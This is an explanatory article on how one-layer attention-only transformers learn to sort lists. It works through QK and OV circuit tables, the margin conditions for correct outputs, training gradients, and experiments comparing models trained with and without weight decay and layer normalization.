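# Correct outputs and messy internal algorithms in sorting transformers

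## The sorting task and the parts of a one-layer transformer

A sorting model is a small transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) that learns from examples to output the elements of a list in increasing order, one at a time. It can sort every test list correctly even when the tables researchers compute from its weights look noisy and show no clear sorting algorithm.

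Einar and Jasmina Urdshals report in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* that a model without weight decay and layer normalization (both explained below) reached 100 percent accuracy with a "significantly noisier" solution. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out from a network's weights what computation it performs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with the simplest transformers they could because modern language models are so large and complex. Sorting suits this kind of study because the right answer is not in dispute and the whole model can be shown in a few heatmaps.

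### The task

The model receives an unsorted list, then a separator, then the same list in order:

8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8

Each item is a token, an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. At every position the model predicts the next token, using only the token at that position and those before it. The correct prediction is 3 at SEP, 5 at the 3 that follows SEP, and 8 at the 5 after that. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, write the target outputs for this example as x, x, x, 3, 5, 8, x, where x marks a position that training ignores. The unsorted numbers come in random order, so there is nothing to learn from predicting them, and nothing follows the final 8. Since the input already contains the correct sorted list, each scored prediction is a separate problem, and a wrong output at one position does not affect the next.

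Urdshals and Urdshals took the setup from a public challenge that Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, posted in October 2023. Their standard lists have ten numbers from 0 to 50, and the vocabulary has 52 tokens including SEP. No number occurs twice in a list, so the answer is always the smallest number in the list that is greater than the current one. This rule would fail if numbers could repeat, because the next number might equal the current one. In a write-up from a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained sorting models on lists with and without repeats and found the version with repeats much harder to interpret.

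### From a token to an answer

This example follows the 3 right after SEP, where the model should answer 5. The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, which is the token's row in a matrix $W_E$. In the standard model of Urdshals and Urdshals, these vectors have 96 entries. Each position then has one running vector, called the residual stream, and later steps only add to it.

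An attention head then brings in information from other positions. Write $x_i$ for the vector at the current position and $x_j$ for the vector at some position $j$ that the head might read from. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The match between query and key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

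$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{48}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The 48 is the length of the query and key vectors in this model. The head uses the shares $a_{ij}$ to compute a weighted sum of vectors from the other positions, $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. The standard model has two heads, which work in parallel on the same input and both add their results to the residual stream.

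The last step is the unembedding, in which a matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into 52 raw scores called logits, one for each token. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer. The whole model is one round of attention between an embedding and an unembedding. Large language models stack many such rounds and put another kind of layer, the MLP, between them. "Attention-only" sorting models are easier to analyze because they have no MLP layers, the part that Elhage and colleagues found hardest to understand.

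### Two tables for each head

Elhage and colleagues noticed that a head's work comes apart into two pieces. Where the head reads from depends only on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and what it writes once it has read depends only on $W_V$ and $W_O$. In a one-layer model one can multiply each pair by the embedding and unembedding matrices, so that the result has tokens on both sides:

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

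Both are square tables with 52 rows and 52 columns. (Notation varies. Elhage and colleagues write the matrices in the opposite order, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the same two names for the inner products alone, without embedding or unembedding.)

The QK circuit has a row for each current token and a column for each token the head might attend to. Here is an invented one for a vocabulary of three numbers, with the division by $\sqrt{48}$ already done:

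| Current token | attends to 3 | attends to 5 | attends to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the current token is 3, the model uses the top row. It can attend to 8, 3, 5, SEP and the current 3. Without SEP, the softmax of the scores 2, 0, 4 and 0 gives about 85 percent of the attention to the 5, 12 percent to the 8, and 3 percent to the two 3s together. The bottom row never matters, because in this vocabulary an 8 can only come last in a sorted list, and training ignores the output at that position.

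In the OV circuit a row stands for the token that receives attention, and a column for a possible output:

| Attended token | logit of 3 | logit of 5 | logit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This is a copying table, so when the head attends to a number, that number's logit rises. Weighting the rows by the attention shares gives logits of about 0.3 for 3, 8.5 for 5 and 1.2 for 8, so the model outputs 5.

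Adding the same constant to every entry in a row of the QK table does not change the attention pattern, because the softmax depends only on differences within the row. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn that QK values are not comparable between different current tokens. Qi and Zhong shifted each row of their tables so that its largest entry was zero before plotting them. Without a correction like this, a heatmap can look noisy because of stripes and jumps between rows that have no effect on attention.

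*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes attention patterns as already legible, since anyone can plot them, but calls the OV circuit the opaque half, because the vectors that a head moves have no coordinates a person could name. This problem mostly disappears in sorting models. With a single layer and 52 tokens, the OV circuit translates directly into a table of effects on outputs, with 2,704 entries per head. Elhage and colleagues put the same table at about 2.5 billion entries for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

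### What the tables leave out

The two tables describe only how tokens affect one another, but most transformers also add a positional embedding to each token's embedding to encode where the token stands in the sequence. If $e_i$ is the token part and $p_i$ the position part, the score before scaling is $(e_i + p_i)\,W_Q W_K^T\,(e_j + p_j)^T$, which multiplies out into four terms. The QK table holds only the term with both $e_i$ and $e_j$. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a related model that finds the largest number in a list, splits both circuits into token and position parts for this reason. How much the omitted terms matter has to be measured. In their model for lists without repeats, Qi and Zhong found that the position of the attended token had minimal effect on the QK table. The position of the current token shifted attention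 somewhat, towards larger numbers late in the list, but not enough to disrupt the pattern.

The tables also omit layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, so that the vector has a standard size before the next part of the model uses it. A one-layer model usually does this twice, once before the head and once before the unembedding. The rescaling before the unembedding has little effect on the tables, because it divides all the logits at a position by the same number, which changes how confident the model is but not which logit is highest. The rescaling before the head matters more, because it divides each token's vector by that token's own spread. Without it, a token with an unusually large embedding produces an unusually large column in the QK table, a difference that normalization removes when the model runs. Some of the unevenness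 in such a table may therefore come from how researchers compute it. The noisy model from the opening had no layer normalization, so its noise needs another explanation.

The current token's own vector also stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding without passing through the heads, contributing $W_E W_U$ to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. It carries no information about the rest of the list, but it could still help a sorting model, for instance by lowering the scores of all numbers up to the current one. A transformer with no attention has only this path, and MatthewBaggins's *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* looked at how such "zero-layer" models handle the same task.

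### Loss, accuracy and weight decay

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For sorting models this is the cross-entropy: convert the logits into probabilities with a softmax, take minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct output, and average over all $N$ scored positions,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n(\text{correct}).$$

Accuracy measures only whether the highest logit belongs to the right token. In the worked example, with logits of 0.3, 8.5 and 1.2, the loss is about 0.001. If the 8.5 were 2.0, the answer would still be 5, but the loss would be about 0.49. A model can therefore have perfect accuracy and still have plenty of loss to remove, so training keeps changing its weights.

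Token accuracy is the share of individual outputs that are correct, and list accuracy is the share of lists with no errors. The two agree at 100 percent, but below that list accuracy is much stricter. If a model gets 99 percent of its outputs right and its errors are independent, it sorts only about 90 percent of ten-number lists correctly. Qi and Zhong report list accuracy on 4,000 random lists per model. Their model for fixed-length lists with repeats scored 98.6 percent, with a loss of 0.015.

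At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size, in addition to the adjustment that lowers the loss. Urdshals and Urdshals used a decay setting of 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.001, which in the common form of the rule shrinks each weight by five millionths of its size per step. This adds up over the tens of thousands of steps in training. A weight that doesn't help lower the loss drifts towards zero, while a useful one settles where the shrinkage and the loss adjustments balance. Many researchers therefore expect weight decay to produce simpler networks, which makes removing it an obvious experiment for anyone interested in noise.

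### Three things "messy" can mean

When people describe a network's algorithm as messy, they may have quite different situations in mind.

One kind of messiness is random-looking variation around a rule. Sorting provides an unusually good standard for identifying it. Urdshals and Urdshals argue that when a model compares two numbers in order to sort them, only the difference between them should matter. The score with which 10 attends to 12 should then equal the score with which 30 attends to 32, and a clean QK table would be constant along every line parallel to its diagonal, except near the ends of the number range. Scatter along those lines is noise in the plainest sense, with the rule still visible beneath it.

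Some models may use several rules at once. Qi and Zhong suspect, though they say they are not certain, that their model for lists with repeats combines a method that looks for the next larger number with one that computes each element of the sorted list from its position. MatthewBaggins also found that the attention pattern was clearest in models with a single head, and that models with more heads used more complex algorithms. Averaging away small irregularities would not reveal a single rule in a model that combines several.

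The rule may also change across the range of inputs. In his solution to the October challenge, in *Mech Interp Challenge November*, McDougall (2023) found that one of the two heads handled values from roughly 28 to 37 and the other handled most of the rest. In either head's table alone, the pattern starts and stops for no apparent reason. Comparing the tables shows that the gaps in one match the active range of the other, so a short description covers both.

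These situations can overlap. In Qi and Zhong's model, the QK table spreads attention fairly evenly among the numbers 0 to 4. Among 5 to 9, it shows some of the pattern of the next-larger-number method, in which a token attends to numbers greater than itself and, roughly, more to the smaller of these. So the suspected mixture of algorithms also varies with the number range. Calling something "noisy" always means comparing it with the best short rule found so far. McDougall's two heads would count as noisy against the rule that every head copies every number, but as fairly clean once the boundaries are known.

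## How an attention head sorts, and how much error it tolerates

One attention head can sort a list without repeated numbers by attending to the smallest number larger than the current one and copying it to the output. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly of the MatthewBaggins project described a head of this kind in January 2023. It attends to numbers in the unsorted part of the input that are greater than the current one, giving more weight to those closer to it. Qi and Zhong found the same rule that month in their model for lists without repeats.

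McDougall's challenge model has two heads instead of one. He asked entrants to reverse-engineer it completely and construct lists that would make it fail. His solutions confirm the attend-and-copy rule, except that on some lists the model attends mostly to the wrong number and still gives the right answer.

### A ranking in every row

The QK table's entries are fixed after training, so the score with which 10 attends to 12 is the same whether or not the list also contains an 11. The head can still find the smallest larger number in the list because each row of the table ranks the possible numbers. The number just above the current one gets the highest score, the number after that gets a somewhat lower score, and so on upwards, while everything up to the current number gets a very low score. The softmax compares only the tokens in the input, so the highest-ranked one among them gets most of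 the attention.

Here is an ideal QK table for lists of three numbers from 1 to 5. The values are invented, and they are the scores that go into the softmax.

| Current token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The matching OV table extends the copying table from the three-number example to five numbers, with 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

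For the list 4, 1, 3, the 1 scores 12 at SEP, the 3 scores 6 and the 4 scores 3, so the 1 receives more than 99 percent of the attention and the model outputs 1. At the next position, where the current token is 1, the 3 scores 9 and the 4 scores 6, which gives the 3 about 95 percent of the attention and the 4 about 5 percent. The OV table turns these shares into logits of about 9.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 4. A 2 would have scored 12, but the list contains no 2, so that entry has no effect. At the 3, only the 4 scores above zero, and it receives practically all the attention.

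In this table each step to the right lowers the score by 3. Call this slope $g$, let $y$ be the correct next number, and let $z$ be a larger number in the list that lies $\delta$ above $y$. Their shares of attention then have the ratio

$$\frac{a_z}{a_y} = e^{-g\delta}.$$

With a slope of 3, $z$ gets 5 percent as much attention as $y$ when the two are direct neighbours and about a quarter of a percent as much when they are two apart, so close neighbours are harder to tell apart. Urdshals and Urdshals explain the purpose of the slope with a list containing 10, 12 and 15. When the current token is 10, they assume that the OV table copies 12 and 15 equally strongly. Only the QK table can then favour 12 over 15, and it does so by the slope times 3, the distance between them.

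Numbers that the model has already output are easier to exclude, although there are many of them. At the last scored step of a ten-number list, nine numbers appear in both the unsorted and sorted parts of the input. With SEP, that makes 19 incorrect tokens and one correct one. In the ideal table, each of the 19 scores 12 points less than the number directly above the current one, so together they take about 0.01 percent of the attention when that number is the answer.

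Finding the largest number in a list is related to sorting but simpler. The models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* do it by attending exponentially more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) was a public puzzle in which entrants had to work out the algorithms of two attention-only models that did the same task with 100 percent accuracy. A single ranking of the numbers is enough for this task because the largest number does not depend on the current token, whereas a sorting head needs a ranking that starts at a different place for each current token.

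### Attending to the wrong number

Suppose a list contains three numbers close together, $x < y < z$, and the current token is $x$. The head should attend mostly to $y$, but McDougall reported that in his model $x$ often attends more to $z$. With the pure copying table above, the model would then output $z$ and skip $y$, yet it still outputs $y$. He named Vlad K the challenge's best solver for noticing these unexpected attention patterns and working out how the model compensates for them.

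The compensation happens in the OV circuit. When the head attends to a number, that number's logit rises a lot, the logits of slightly smaller numbers rise a little, and the logits of slightly larger numbers fall a little. Attention to $y$ therefore also lowers the slightly larger $z$'s logit a little, and attention to $z$ also raises $y$'s logit a little, so both side effects favour the smaller number.

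This pattern makes sense because if $z$ is in the list and larger than the current number, the answer is either $z$ or something smaller. Lowering the logits of numbers above $z$ is therefore safe, while a number just below $z$ could still be right. The off-diagonal entries follow a short rule, although they would count as noise if judged against the rule "copy what you attend to". The single-head model of Urdshals and Urdshals also ends training with stripes beside the diagonal of its OV table, but they do not say whether the stripes have this function.

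### The condition for a right answer

How far can attention stray before the answer changes? The logit of a possible output $t$ is the attention-weighted sum of OV entries, plus the direct path from the current token $c$, written $D[c,t]$:

$$\ell_t = \sum_j a_j\,\text{OV}[x_j,t] + D[c,t].$$

This leaves out the effect of positions. In the models studied in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the position part of the OV circuit is negligible and attention depends only on which numbers are present. Qi and Zhong's results for sorting are broadly similar.

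Now suppose that nearly all the attention goes to $y$ and $z$, and set the direct path aside. The two logits are

$$\ell_y = a_y\,\text{OV}[y,y] + a_z\,\text{OV}[z,y], \qquad \ell_z = a_y\,\text{OV}[y,z] + a_z\,\text{OV}[z,z].$$

The model prefers $y$ to $z$ when the margin $\ell_y - \ell_z$ is positive. Collecting the terms for each attended token gives

$$a_y\big(\text{OV}[y,y]-\text{OV}[y,z]\big) > a_z\big(\text{OV}[z,z]-\text{OV}[z,y]\big).$$

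The left side is the attention to $y$ times the advantage $y$ gains per unit of attention. The right side is the same product for $z$. A head can give $z$ more attention and still output $y$ if $y$ gains more per unit.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the head put 0.45 of its attention on $y$ and 0.50 on $z$, with the remaining 0.05 on tokens that make no difference. Attention to $y$ adds 10 to the logit of $y$ and −2 to that of $z$. Attention to $z$ adds 10 to the logit of $z$ and 3 to that of $y$. The table compares this with pure copying:

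| OV table | logit of $y$ | logit of $z$ | margin | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure copying | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 | $z$ (wrong) |
| With side effects | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 | $y$ (right) |

The condition is $0.45 \times 12 > 0.50 \times 7$, or $5.4 > 3.5$. The answer stays correct until $z$ receives more than 12/7 (about 1.7) times as much attention as $y$.

This limit translates directly into QK scores. Both shares have the same denominator in the softmax, so $a_z/a_y = e^{s_z - s_y}$, where $s_y$ and $s_z$ are the scores of the two tokens. As long as both bracketed differences are positive, the condition becomes

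$$s_z - s_y < \ln\frac{\text{OV}[y,y]-\text{OV}[y,z]}{\text{OV}[z,z]-\text{OV}[z,y]}.$$

For the invented numbers, the right side is $\ln(12/7)$, about 0.54, so the score of $z$ can exceed that of $y$ by up to 0.54 before the model makes a mistake. In the example, it exceeds it by only about 0.11. The ideal QK table puts $y$ ahead of a direct neighbour by 3, so a trained table could depart from that ideal by about 3.5 on this comparison without changing the output.

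Irregularities in the OV table reduce the same margin for error. If the diagonal entries were 8 for $y$ and 12 for $z$, with zeros off the diagonal, the right side would be $\ln(8/12)$, about −0.41. The QK table would then have to put $y$ ahead by at least 0.41, and an orderly ranking easily meets that requirement. Because an error in one table can use up margin that the other provides, judging whether a stray entry does any harm requires looking at both tables.

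The side effects increase the score margin needed at the next step. Once the model has output $y$, the current token is $y$ and the correct answer is $z$. The inequality must now be reversed, and $y$ occurs twice in the input, once in the unsorted list and once in the sorted one. With the same OV entries, the score of $z$ must exceed that of $y$ by at least $\ln(2 \times 12/7)$, about 1.23, compared with $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for pure copying. The ideal table puts $z$ ahead by 12 if the two are direct neighbours, so the increase matters little, provided the QK table does cut attention off at the current number.

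Numbers that are not in the list set a further limit. A number $w$ just below $y$ also gains from attention to $y$, although the list does not contain it. To beat it, the model needs

$$a_y\big(\text{OV}[y,y]-\text{OV}[y,w]\big) + a_z\big(\text{OV}[z,y]-\text{OV}[z,w]\big) > 0.$$

So the OV entries just below a number can help only while they stay well short of the diagonal.

In a model with two heads, both heads add to the same logits, and the condition applies to the sum of their contributions. One head can favour the wrong number by a wide margin as long as the other favours the right number by a wider one. McDougall's heads handle largely separate ranges of numbers, so the single-head condition should describe his model fairly well inside each range and less well near the boundaries. The final layer normalization does not matter here because it cannot change which logit is highest.

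### Accuracy as a set of inequalities

With 52 tokens, the correct token's logit must exceed 51 others. Perfect accuracy therefore requires 51 inequalities to hold at every scored position of every possible list. There are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten different numbers from 0 to 50, so there are far more inequalities than the 10,816 entries in the QK and OV tables of a two-head model.

The inequalities still don't fix the entries, because each one only excludes values on one side of a boundary, whereas an equation such as $\text{OV}[12,12] = 10$ would set an exact value. If a model satisfies every inequality strictly, its smallest margin is positive. The margins change continuously with the weights, so all the weights can change slightly, in any direction, and the answers will stay right. How much the weights can change depends on the smallest margin and on how strongly each weight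 affects it. Large changes are possible in some directions. For example, doubling the unembedding matrix doubles all the logits and changes no answers.

Qi and Zhong give an example of a model that sorts perfectly even though part of its QK table looks wrong. The model has a single head and no layer normalization, and it sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 14. There are only 3,003 possible sorted lists, and it gets them all right. Most entries in its QK table show the expected ranking, but a current number $q$ attends more to itself than to $q+6$, even though $q+6$ is sometimes the correct next number. Each list leaves out five of the fifteen numbers, and a gap of six uses up all five, so only nine sorted lists contain such a gap. The model had its highest loss on one of these, the list 0, 6, 7 and so on up to 14.

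Qi and Zhong think the model sorts these nine lists because it saw all of them in training. That plausibly explains how the weights came about, but the margins still have to be positive. The current number occurs twice in the input, so it should draw more than twice as much attention as the correct answer if position makes no difference. Pure copying would then output the current number again. The off-diagonal OV entries, the direct path or the position terms must make up for this, but Qi and Zhong do not say which.

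A similar tolerance for error appears in a different kind of sorting. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers by reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for success instead of copying correct answers. Each model saw the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 in scrambled order and repeatedly chose two neighbours to swap until the list was in order. The researchers called a model fully accurate if it chose a correct swap for every possible ordering. The last row of attention weights tended to rank the numbers by size, and the researchers counted how many pairs this ranking put in the right order.

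Of the six-number models with an embedding dimension (the length of each token's vector) above 16, 99.2 percent reached full accuracy. The share of pairs of numbers that their attention weights ranked correctly rose with the dimension until about 30, then levelled off at 87 percent, or about 13 of the 15 pairs in a six-number list. In eight-number models with full or nearly full accuracy, it levelled off at 78 percent, or about 22 of 28 pairs. Accuracy stopped rising at smaller dimensions, while the ranking was still improving.

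Part of this tolerance comes from the task, since a scrambled list often has several correct swaps, whereas a list without repeats has exactly one correct next number. Bhalla and colleagues expected a model to swap at the largest difference between neighbouring values in its ranking, but accurate models did so in about 76 percent of moves, so the proposed mechanism is incomplete. Some of the apparent disorder may therefore follow a rule that nobody has identified yet. Either way, full accuracy did not require the attention weights to put every pair in the right order.

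### Why training stops correcting

Since training goes on lowering the loss after every answer is right, one might expect it to clean up whatever accuracy leaves open. The gradient of the cross-entropy shows why it does so only weakly. For a single prediction with correct answer $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability the model assigns minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct output and 0 for all others:

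$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t} = p_t \quad (t \neq y).$$

If $z$ is the only serious rival and $m$ is the margin, then

$$1 - p_y = p_z = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \approx e^{-m},$$

where the approximation holds for large margins. The upward push on the correct logit and the downward push on its rival are both of this size.

| Margin | Probability of the correct output | Push on the logits |
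|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 87% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The push on the OV entry $\text{OV}[y,y]$ is this quantity times the attention to $y$. The push on the QK scores contains yet another factor. If $y$ and $z$ share all the attention, write $d_y$ and $d_z$ for the two bracketed differences in the condition above, so that $m = a_y d_y - a_z d_z$. Differentiating the softmax gives

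$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = -(1-p_y)\,a_y a_z\,(d_y+d_z).$$

Once the head puts almost all its attention on $y$, the factor $a_z$ is close to zero, which is another reason the score stops mattering. A QK row can keep irregular values among scores that are far enough apart, because further changes barely alter the attention.

In a simple model of training where the margin $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, the margin grows like the logarithm of training time, so equal increases take longer and longer. Starting from zero, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

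Results from Urdshals and Urdshals fit this account. They varied the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the training lists by about a factor of ten and measured the slope of the trained QK tables relative to the overall size of the weights. Lists with smaller gaps produced steeper slopes, and the product of slope and average gap hardly changed. A line fitted to this product starts at 0.468 and rises by 0.004 for each extra unit of gap. They conclude that the slope grows until it is "good enough" to separate typical neighbours, after which further improvement has little effect on the loss. Their calculation treats every gap in a dataset as equal to the average and each row as a straight line. They did not test the explanation by changing the slopes directly.

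Training pushes weakly when the margin is large, and also when a situation is rare, because it averages the gradient over many predictions. When random ten-number lists from 0 to 50 are sorted, about 20 percent of neighbouring pairs differ by exactly 1, about 0.5 percent by 20 or more, and about 0.005 percent by 30 or more. The standard training set of Urdshals and Urdshals has 150,000 lists, so about 70 of its 1.35 million gaps should be 30 or more.

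The effect is visible in their standard model. They divided the useful part of its QK tables into nine regions and recorded how often each one matters and how well the model predicts there. In the five regions next to the diagonal, which account for nearly all predictions after the first number of a list, the average loss is between 0.022 and 0.039 and the scores fall from left to right as they should. Three regions further out together account for less than 1 percent of predictions and have average losses of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.62. The scores slope the wrong way in the region with a loss of 0.30 and are almost flat in the one with a loss of 0.62. They also slope the wrong way in the ninth region, which never contains the correct answer in the training data.

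A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a probability of about 54 percent for the correct output, just above the one half needed to guarantee that no rival has a higher logit. Because 0.62 is an average, individual predictions can still be wrong. McDougall likewise found that lists with large jumps can make his model fail, which he attributed to their rarity in training. By a rough calculation from the figures of Urdshals and Urdshals, the push from the region with a loss of 0.62 is about five times weaker than that from the most common region, where the loss is 0.033. The rare predictions are much worse, but too few to make up the difference.

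The gradient shrinks without reaching zero, and theorists have shown in simpler settings that what remains can still shape the solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a linear rule can classify without error. Gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction converges to the solution with the largest possible margin. This is a reason to continue training after the last error has disappeared, but the convergence is extremely slow, only logarithmic in the convergence of the loss. The solution with the largest margin may also look messy to a person reading its tables.

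These results do not carry over directly to sorting models, which learn their embeddings and attention patterns as well as the final classifier. Sorting models also usually train with a different optimizer, Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If all gradients shrink by the same factor, Adam's steps stay about the same size, so small gradients alone do not stop the weights from changing. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) derives which solutions Adam tends toward when there are more than two classes, but again for a linear classifier on fixed embeddings.

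With Adam, therefore, the weights may keep moving even as the gradient on most table entries fades. Most of the remaining gradient comes from predictions with small margins. The resulting updates also affect other entries, because the whole table shares weights and changing one token's embedding changes its entire row and column in the QK table. Entries that matter only for predictions with large margins may stay where early training left them, or drift as a side effect of corrections made elsewhere. Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks every weight even when the margins are already large.

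## Sorting models trained with and without weight decay and layer normalization

If weight decay removes internal disorder that training for accuracy leaves behind, a model trained without it should keep more of that disorder and still sort accurately. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals trained models with all four combinations of weight decay and layer normalization (both, either one alone, and neither) for work they posted online in August 2024 and expanded into a paper in January 2025. They were more interested in whether the two heads would still divide the numbers between them, as in McDougall's model, than in this disorder. They call that division vocabulary-splitting.

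All four models otherwise follow the standard setup, with one attention-only layer, two heads and lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Training goes through the 150,000 lists in batches of 512, so one pass takes 293 steps. The slowest run made about 200 passes before its loss levelled off at step 60,060. That much repetition could let a model memorize the lists, but Urdshals and Urdshals found no difference in loss between the training lists and lists not used in training.

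### Measuring order in a table

In *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, the two researchers put numbers on what the eye sees in a heatmap. Their translational symmetry score measures how even a table's values are along lines parallel to the diagonal. For each entry $W_{i,j}$ away from the table's edge, they measure how far it departs from the average of its two neighbours across the diagonal direction. From this they subtract how far it departs from the average of its two neighbours along the diagonal direction:

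$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\Big(\big|W_{i,j}-\tfrac12(W_{i-1,j+1}+W_{i+1,j-1})\big|-\big|W_{i,j}-\tfrac12(W_{i-1,j-1}+W_{i+1,j+1})\big|\Big)}{\sum_{i,j}\overline{W}}$$

Here $\overline{W}$ is the average entry, which makes the score independent of the table's overall scale. The subtraction is meant to keep a completely flat table, which is also even along the diagonal, from getting a high score.

Take two invented OV tables for a vocabulary of four numbers:

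$$A=\begin{pmatrix}6&0&0&0\\0&6&0&0\\0&0&6&0\\0&0&0&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&1&0&0\\0&4&1&0\\1&0&7&0\\0&0&1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both tables copy, since the largest entry in every row is on the diagonal. Only the four inner entries count towards the score. The 7 in $B$ differs by 7 from its neighbours across the diagonal, which are both 0, and by 3 from its neighbours along the diagonal, which are both 4, so it contributes $7 - 3 = 4$. The other inner entries contribute 1.5, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 6. $\overline{W}$ is taken over the same four entries, so the denominator is 12 and the score of $B$ is $6/12 = 0.5$. In $A$ the two inner 6s contribute 6 each, the denominator is again 12, and the score is 1.

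The score can be misleading. A diagonal that falls evenly from 8 to 6, 4 and 2 also scores 1, because each inner entry equals the average of its neighbours, even though the table treats small and large numbers differently. A more serious problem is that a QK table's score can change when attention does not. Adding a constant to a whole row has no effect on attention, but if $A$ were a QK table, adding 10 to every entry of its second row would lower the score from 1 to about 0.06. The score also depends on the kind of pattern in the table. Pure copying scores 1 at any size, while sharp stripes of alternating sign can score higher. When a reader asked about the measure, Urdshals and Urdshals called it somewhat arbitrary and suggested that standard deviations along and across the diagonal would have worked about as well.

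Head overlap compares the tables of two heads. For tables $A$ and $B$ it is

$$O = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}|A_{i,j}-B_{i,j}|}{\sum_{i,j}|A_{i,j}|+\sum_{i,j}|B_{i,j}|}.$$

If the two tables above belonged to the two heads of one model, their differences would add up to 10 and the entries in each table to 24, giving an overlap of $1-10/48$, or 0.79. The overlap is 0 for two heads that copy entirely separate numbers, and also for two heads with exactly opposite tables, although these cover the same numbers. Overlap also depends on strength, so a head with the same pattern as $A$ but half the strength overlaps with it by only 0.67. For a two-head model, Urdshals and Urdshals average the overlap of the QK tables with that of the OV tables.

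The third measure, circuit rank, adds up the matrix ranks of all the QK and OV tables. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, where a pattern is one row multiplied by a separate number for each line of the table. Each head works through vectors of length 48, so no table can have a rank above 48, and two heads, with two tables each, start training with a total of 192. A perfect copying table for 51 numbers would need rank 51, so one head can only approximate it. If the error is spread evenly over all the numbers, the stray entries are typically about 3.5 percent as large as the diagonal. Low rank therefore conflicts with clean copying, which matters for one of the four runs.

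### The four runs

The accuracies in the table come from both the post and the paper. The symmetry and overlap values come only from the post, because the paper keeps just one of the three measures, circuit rank.

| Layer normalization | Weight decay | Accuracy | Peak symmetry | Head overlap | Circuit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | about 1.75 | moderate | falls |
| No | Yes | about 90% | about 1.25 | lower than with both | falls steeply, early |
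| Yes | No | sorts from step 133 | about 0.8 | higher than with both | constant |
| No | No | 100% | about 0.35 | about 0.6, the highest | constant |

Removing weight decay lowers the symmetry score by 0.95 with layer normalization and by 0.9 without it. Removing layer normalization lowers the score by 0.5 with weight decay and by 0.45 without it. The two effects are roughly additive, and the effect of weight decay is nearly twice as large. Accuracy does not follow the symmetry score. The model trained with neither has the least regular tables but sorts perfectly, while the model trained with only weight decay has the second most regular tables but gets stuck at about 90 percent accuracy. Removing layer normalization does not explain this failure by itself, because the model trained with neither also lacks it.

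Urdshals and Urdshals do not specify whether the 90 percent refers to single outputs or whole lists. If it refers to outputs and errors are independent, the model would sort only about 35 percent of ten-number lists without a mistake. Their paper states that this model never reached 100 percent, which is consistent with the post. For the model trained without weight decay or layer normalization, the 100 percent figure appears only in the post. The paper describes that model's circuits as capable of sorting by step 391 but gives no percentage, so the best-known case of a perfect score with a messy internal algorithm rests on a single informal report.

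The two models trained without weight decay have noisy tables, but the main patterns are still recognizable. Their OV tables have a diagonal, their QK tables have a band of higher values above the diagonal, and the heads still divide the numbers between them, though the division is clear only for numbers below about 20. The model with layer normalization but no weight decay also reached the lowest loss in the study on lists like those it trained on. Urdshals and Urdshals found this unsurprising. Weight decay keeps weights from growing and widening the margins, so a model trained without it can reach a loss closer to zero, even if its tables are noisy.

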